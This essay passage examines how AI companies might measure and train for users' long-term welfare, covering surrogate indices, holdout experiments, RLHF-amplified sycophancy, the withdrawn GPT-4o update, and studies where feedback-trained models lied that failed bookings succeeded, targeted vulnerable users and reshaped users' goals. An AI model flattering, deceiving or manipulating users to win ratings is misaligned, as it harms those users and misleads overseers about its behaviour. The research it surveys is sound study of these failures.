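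Long-term effects are also harder to predict for a product that people keep using. After a training course ends, its effects may soon be visible in early measurements, but a programmer who uses an assistant every morning is still receiving the treatment in month 11. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) argues that surrogate methods can't reliably capture the effect of such a treatment from a short experiment. If the 0.3 units build up evenly over the year, only 0.025 have been lost after a month, so even a perfect skill test would record very little of the harm. The paper instead proposes learning from the short experiment how the effect develops and projecting it forward, assuming that it keeps developing the same way.

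### Forecasting podcast habits at Spotify

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that Spotify uses to recommend podcasts. Spotify wants to recommend shows that people will keep listening to, so it counts "60-day return days", the number of days a listener comes back to a show in the 60 days after discovering it, excluding the first day. "Active days" also include the first day. For a newly released show, neither number is known until two months have passed.

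Spotify ranks shows by this score:

```
score = chance of a discovery if shown × expected active days after a discovery
```

The researchers compared two ways of estimating the second factor. The existing system used data only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, so it gave every new show a default value. The new system also used partial records. It started with a prior based on how people had listened to past shows, then updated it each day with a Bayesian filter.

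Suppose past shows averaged 3 active days per listener, with a standard deviation of 1 between shows. After ten days, listening data for a new show suggest 5 active days, with a standard error of 1. The filter weights the two sources equally and estimates 4. If more data reduce the standard error to 0.5 and still suggest 5 days, the estimate rises to 4.6.

In simulations based on real listening records, this approach did only slightly worse than an algorithm that had all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm that used only whether people returned on the second day did much worse, and kept making poor choices as data accumulated.

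Spotify then ran a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. It randomly assigned each user to one of the two systems, which ranked a shelf of unfamiliar podcasts on the home page. These are the changes under the new system for each recommendation that appeared on a user's screen:

| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
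| 60-day active days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| 60-day return days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |
| 60-day listening minutes | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

Across all shows, the system would have looked slightly worse if judged by discoveries alone, even though people listened longer to the shows they found. Spotify has since adopted the method to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners.

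The method doesn't need the surrogacy assumption, because it treats early listening as an imperfect sign of later listening and corrects its estimate as data from the remaining days arrive. But the late outcome it predicts is still retention, which can be high for a programmer who has come to depend on an assistant.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system at Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. To choose its early signals, they looked for behaviour that came before occasional users became regular ones. Whether some signals predicted more or less regular use depended on how they were measured. Users who clicked more than usual were more likely to become regular users, but those who clicked more than usual per image shown were less likely to. They conclude that the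 raw count mostly reflected shallow browsing. Pinterest's late outcome is also continued use, so its system has the same limitation.

### A new model changes what the signals mean

The comparability assumption is harder to defend for assistants than for job training, because a new model can change what users attempt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an example to show how this can make a better model look worse. 100 users of each model start with a routine request, such as an email to reschedule a meeting. Users who get an unusable draft leave. Those who get a usable but generic draft make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one trust the assistant with something harder, such as raising a concern about their team's direction.

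| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Routine requests in second round | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests in second round | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts in second round | 83% | 72% |

The new model is as good as the old one on routine requests and much better on difficult ones, but its overall success rate is lower because its users attempt difficult requests more often. If past users with higher success rates made more progress, a surrogate index based on success rate would predict that the new model harms people.

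A model can also raise its score by steering users towards easy requests. Li therefore recommends reporting the mix of requests along with the success rate for each kind. Testing the old and new models on identical requests would show that the new one is better, but would not measure the benefit of people attempting harder work. Users may also need time to discover what a new model can do, because they learned from using the old one not to ask for it.

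A more flattering model can also change how ratings relate to progress, as it can for complaints, so the predicted gain of 0.2 units might not be real. In an experiment comparing the old model with the new one, this change violates both surrogacy and comparability, because users with equal ratings progress differently in the two arms. If both arms use the new model, say with two styles of tutoring, surrogacy may hold within the experiment, but an index learned from the old model's users can still be wrong for both arms.

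A company might try to save more time by having language models simulate users' reactions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that this adds a second surrogate step. The simulated reactions have to predict people's early reactions, which in turn have to predict the late outcome, so the company needs assumptions for both steps.

### Checking predictions against late results

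The most direct check is a holdout group, a random set of users who keep the old version while everyone else gets the new one. In one Facebook holdout group, the algorithm that ranks posts used fewer measures of quality, including those aimed at clickbait. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users were more active by most measures after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions, but less active than other users after two years. YouTube found a similar reversal when it ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it rose above that of a holdout group.

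Most of the workshop's experts thought such reversals were rare, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that there is little systematic public evidence. The known cases often involve content quality, where something that appeals to people at first gradually puts them off. An assistant that flatters users more, or does more of their work, could plausibly follow the same pattern.

For an assistant, a holdout group has several drawbacks:

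- Its members go without improvements, and some may switch to a competitor's assistant.
- If everyone else gets a new model every four months, a year-long comparison measures the combined effect of several releases. Sigerson and colleagues list separating such effects as an open problem.
- Like any trial, it reveals effects on welfare only if the company measures welfare in both groups. Facebook and YouTube measured activity.

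The company can also re-estimate the index after each release. But if the outcome takes a year to measure and the company releases a model every four months, its newest complete data always come from a model it has since replaced. It can partly address this by checking predictions at intermediate dates, as Athey and colleagues suggest. If the first month's signals fail to predict unaided skill after three months, the company has little reason to trust them to predict it after a year.

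Tracking several outcomes can reveal harm that one measure misses. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, 2026) describes changes that look beneficial at first and neutral later, but reduce total value because users leave. For the junior programmer, a company could predict unaided skill, life satisfaction and continued use separately, because a combined score could hide a fall in predicted skill behind a rise in predicted use.

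Companies can also test an index on past experiments with known late results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict results over 63 days. The index and the actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, though, because that share of the 63-day results was not statistically significant. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% had a significant benefit over 63 days and none was significantly harmful. Those launches would have included 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit.

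The 63-day outcome at Netflix was an average of the same daily metric that the index used, and it included the first 14 days. Predicting skill or life satisfaction from chat ratings is much harder, so we can't judge from these figures how well it would work.

Past experiments can also replace the index. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. They found that the effects of the tested changes followed a different pattern over time than the outcomes themselves, which is evidence that surrogacy and comparability do not both hold there. Their method therefore predicts late effects from early effects, using the past experiments that most resemble the new one. If past models that raised ratings by about 0.4 went on to reduce progress by 0.1 on average, the method would predict the same loss for a new model with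 a similar effect on ratings, even if users who give higher ratings generally progress more. On DoorDash's data, it outperformed comparable surrogate methods.

However, this method needs many past experiments, because each one counts as only one data point. DoorDash could collect enough because its experiments needed to last only 55 days. To predict skill after a year, an AI company would first have to run many year-long experiments, and most would involve models it no longer offers.

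Even a large collection of past experiments can mislead a company that starts trying to raise the surrogate. One workshop participant gave an example in which engagement after seven days might have predicted engagement after 60 days. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, seven-day engagement will rise, but the past relationship gives no reason to expect that people will still be engaged after 60 days.

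## Training an assistant on an estimate of welfare

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that a reward model scores highly. If the score is an estimate of welfare, training favours any answers that the estimate overrates, even if they were too rare in the logs to affect the company's checks. Training can therefore inflate the estimate without anyone looking for a way to do so, whereas a team that sends notifications to raise a surrogate has to think of that trick first.

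### How a rare answer becomes the usual one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of this training. The company rewards high scores but penalises the assistant for moving far from its original behaviour, which leads to:

```
new share of an answer = old share × e^(β × score) / constant
```

β is the strength of the optimisation, and the constant makes the shares add up to 100%.

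Suppose an assistant gives the junior programmer three kinds of answer. The rarest is finished code with a remark that she could now write it herself. She likes this so much that she stops practising, but the estimate counts only her delight:

| Answer | Share in the logs | Estimated welfare | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Finished code | 59.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Code with false reassurance | 0.1% | 4 | −2 |

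Average welfare in the logs is 1.403 by the estimate and 1.397 in truth, so the estimate looks excellent. The formula then gives these results:

| β | Share with false reassurance | Average estimate | Average true welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.05 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 48% | 2.93 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 88% | 3.75 | −1.52 |

Mild training helps the programmer because the assistant gives her hints instead of plain code. A company that measured her true welfare at this stage would conclude that the estimate was safe to optimise. With stronger training, the assistant mostly gives her false reassurance, and the estimate keeps rising while she becomes worse off than before training. The comparability assumption behind surrogates fails here because training selects answers for which the old relation between score and welfare doesn't hold.

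Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a standard assistant write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more answers to choose from, the one they kept endorsed the belief more often on questions where the reward model favoured endorsement and less often on the others, so optimisation can make an assistant more truthful where the score already favours the truth.

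They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from increasing such agreement. They prove that this changes the result of training as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also corrects only a fault that someone has already noticed. False reassurance about the programmer's skill would need its own detector.

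### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of training at Meta, using the heart emoji that users can add to a chatbot's message. Users add one to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and checked it on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts. The model's average prediction for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

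They then trained the chatbot to raise the prediction, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the prediction and by 28% with a larger one. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight. Too much optimisation also produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, which may be why goodbyes receive them. The prediction that hearts would increase was still correct, but a heart given for a goodbye is weaker evidence that the answer was good. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, but this was measured on a chatbot that had not been trained to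 collect hearts.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

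Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, although none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the model because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

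The experiment was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should do well on such measures whether or not it helps people. The testers' unease was vaguer, but it didn't depend on ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns, even when experiment results look good, and to testing for sycophancy before release.

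OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

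### When only a few users reward harm

Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more extreme version of this failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, one had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, and another had learned to encourage a harmful habit when users wanted it to.

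The second behaviour appeared even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. An average can easily hide harm to such a small group. If an assistant makes 98% of users better off by 1 unit and the other 2% worse off by 10 units, the average gain is still 0.78 units.

Adding safety data during training did little to reduce the harm. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying but led it to discourage people from booking. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

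Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, which they designed so that harmful answers could win their approval. Their study shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. Effects reported later were milder. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye, and OpenAI's update made its model flatter people. In *Who's in Charge?*, selecting the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not make disempowering answers more common.

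### Whose goals judge the result

In all these cases, the score misses something that people already want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that can also change what people want. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned from training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

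Suppose the junior programmer starts the year wanting to learn. One assistant gives her hints, and she keeps that goal. Another gives her finished code and spends the first month persuading her that nobody needs to write code any more. From the second month on, she wants only to delegate. These are illustrative values for the whole year, spread evenly over its months:

| | Judged by the goal of learning | Judged by the goal of delegating |
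|---|---|---|
| Hints | 72 | 24 |
| Persuasion and finished code | −48 | 120 |
| No assistant | 36 | 0 |

One answer is to judge the year by the goals she has at the end. Persuasion then scores 120, and hints score 72 because she still wants to learn. This answer is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight, but it lets the assistant influence the goals used to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human feedback resembles this approach, because people give feedback after the assistant has had a chance to influence them. The reflective judgement U has the same weakness.

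Judging each month by her goals in that month doesn't help much. The first month of persuasion scores −4 and each of the other eleven scores 10, for a total of 106. An assistant that planned no more than three months ahead would choose hints, because the running total for persuasion is higher only from the fourth month. But planning over short periods creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts people now but loses their trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

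Hints score higher by her original goals, 72 to −48. But if she starts a business in June and, for good reasons, stops caring about writing code herself, the assistant would keep teaching her or even try to restore her old ambition. This standard also doesn't prevent an assistant from changing people. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

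The assistant could instead use the goals she would have had without it. If she would have started the business anyway, it could switch to finished code in June. But nobody can observe those goals, for the same reason that nobody can observe Δ for one person. This standard also gives the assistant no credit for helping her develop an interest she would never have developed alone.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which accepts an assistant only if it does at least as well as no assistant when judged by every set of goals the user might come to have. In this example, the rule accepts hints and rejects persuasion. However, if the delegating programmer valued a year without an assistant at 30 instead of 0, the rule would reject hints too, and the only acceptable option would be to have no assistant.

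Another possibility is to treat one set of goals as authoritative, such as those she would have if she were fully informed. Somebody has to choose that set and defend the choice, because the numbers don't determine which goals should count. The same table could describe a teacher who persuades a reluctant pupil to love mathematics, and most people would approve of that. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles the question.

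### Feedback after simulated consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses an easier problem, in which the user's goals stay fixed but she misjudges what will happen. In the main experiment, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. If she rates the conversation before she buys, the chatbot can raise its rating by claiming that a product has a feature it lacks.

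In their method, a language model first simulates what happens after the customer decides, including whether the product meets her requirement. An evaluator then judges the conversation in light of that outcome. The simulator can run without access to what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its score by making her expect a better outcome.

Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the consequences. The customer's true utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if the product failed her requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. After one form of training with immediate feedback, ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility averaged −0.71. With simulated hindsight, ratings averaged 0.41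 and true utility averaged 0.18.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the conversation once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
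| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would have given a company almost no reason to prefer either chatbot.

A weaker simulator still helped: when the 7-billion-parameter chatbot simulated the consequences itself, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But it is easy to simulate whether a television meets a stated requirement. For the junior programmer, the simulator would have to predict how a year of hints affects her skill, which is what the company doesn't know. If it wrongly predicts that reading code teaches her as much as writing it, evaluators will see a simulation in which she thrives on finished code, and training will favour giving it to her. She then doesn't learn, even though the assistant has no incentive to deceive her.

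Liang and colleagues prove that the maximum error from ignoring later events shrinks as the simulated period grows. But if welfare loses 5% of its weight with each month of delay, the maximum error after simulating a year is still 54% of what it is with immediate feedback (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). Hindsight also provides no way to choose between the programmer's earlier and later goals, because a simulated programmer who had been persuaded to delegate would approve of the persuasion.

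### A mode trained on later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues want each major assistant to offer at least one mode trained for outcomes that appear after the conversation, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Users would choose the mode themselves, and could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

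One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer on any given evening, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. No rating of a single answer would penalise that. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could help:

| Signal | Cost | What it needs |
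|---|---|---|
| Features of a single answer, such as inviting the user to consider another perspective | Lowest | Evidence that these features lead to better outcomes |
| A model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation | Higher | Known outcomes to learn from |
| Comparisons of whole conversations by how things turned out | Highest | Outcome reports gathered over time |

The prediction model gives the assistant feedback on every turn. Suppose it predicts an outcome of 5 before the assistant replies, then 6, 4 and 7 after successive answers, and the user eventually reports 6. The assistant receives +1, −2 and +3 for its answers, then −1 when the report arrives. These add up to 1, the reported outcome minus the original prediction. The assistant can't change the original prediction, so it can raise this total only by improving the reported outcome. But if no report arrives,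 the total stays at 2, and training rewards conversations that merely appear to be going well.

Denton and colleagues at Google warn that AI companies could easily repeat a mistake made with recommender systems. Platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention or sustained engagement. These metrics covered a longer period but still didn't measure users' welfare.

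Denton and colleagues also explain why better evidence is rarely used in training. Diary studies and panels follow people over time, but they are hard to scale, and it is difficult to trace a change in someone's life to one behaviour of a model. Their results usually arrive after developers have built the model. Sample size is also a problem, because detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 people in each group by the formula for the programmers' trial. One kind of reply could easily have a smaller effect than that on a year of someone's life. Denton and colleagues want new infrastructure that turns long-term evidence into training objectives, along with ways to use smaller, local studies that don't scale.

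### Noise, privacy and paternalism

One objection to both proposals is that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to train on. Follow-up reports are sparse and biased, and collecting more could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is hard and ask for minimal follow-ups from people who agree to them. They add that engagement and retention already shape people's lives and that nobody audits the effects.

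That reply shows that the current approach has drawbacks too, but not that sparse reports from volunteers would make a better target. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them. Some measures should also be kept out of training altogether so that they can still reveal harm. In the example of false reassurance, the company could have discovered the harm by testing the programmer's unaided skill, provided it had not also trained the assistant to raise that test score without improving the skill.

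Another objection is that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of well-being vary between people and cultures, and they don't want one fixed conception to replace immediate preferences. Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that users should be able to overrule the assistant's pushback or leave the mode. They also say the assistant should briefly explain any pushback by referring to the user's stated goals or to evidence. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

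The user's right to overrule the assistant also depends on how it is trained. If the programmer would learn more by sticking with hints, an assistant rewarded for her later skill has an incentive to talk her out of asking for code. Any limit on how hard it may try to persuade her has to be a separate constraint. Good intentions in the assistant's written reasoning would be weak evidence that its answers are good for her. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the trained models almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being, and such reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer.

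There is also a good case for leaving immediate preference as the default. It produces assistants that are widely useful and not confrontational, and people may abandon one that moralises. A request also contains information that the assistant can't get elsewhere. The programmer knows whether her team meets in five minutes, which an assistant that overrules her may not know. Anderson and colleagues leave the default alone for this reason and ask only for an additional mode. But people who don't foresee their own lapses have no reason to turn it on, as with a tutoring lock.

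A company could also leave the training alone and add a role menu or reminders to the product. These features would be quicker to change and easier to govern, but Anderson and colleagues argue that they will keep conflicting with a model trained to win approval. The GPT-4o episode gives this some support, since OpenAI first changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery and then restored the earlier model.

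### What Anthropic and OpenAI aim for and measure

Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This is close to the informed-preference standard of welfare, and it raises Carroll and colleagues' question about whose reflection counts. A programmer might not endorse relying on an assistant in January, then be persuaded to delegate and endorse it by December.

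According to OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update, its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. This rule is easier to test than reflective endorsement, because a reader can often detect flattery in a single answer, whereas judging reflective endorsement requires knowing the person. But the rule covers much less, since an assistant could give the junior programmer finished code every morning for a year without ever flattering her.

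According to the same 2025 account, OpenAI checked performance on test datasets, safety, expert testers' impressions, and users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use before a release. Research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. OpenAI said it had recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that such use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

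Both companies have also published research closer to users' long-term interests, such as Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* and the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab. Neither study measured how users' lives were going a year later.
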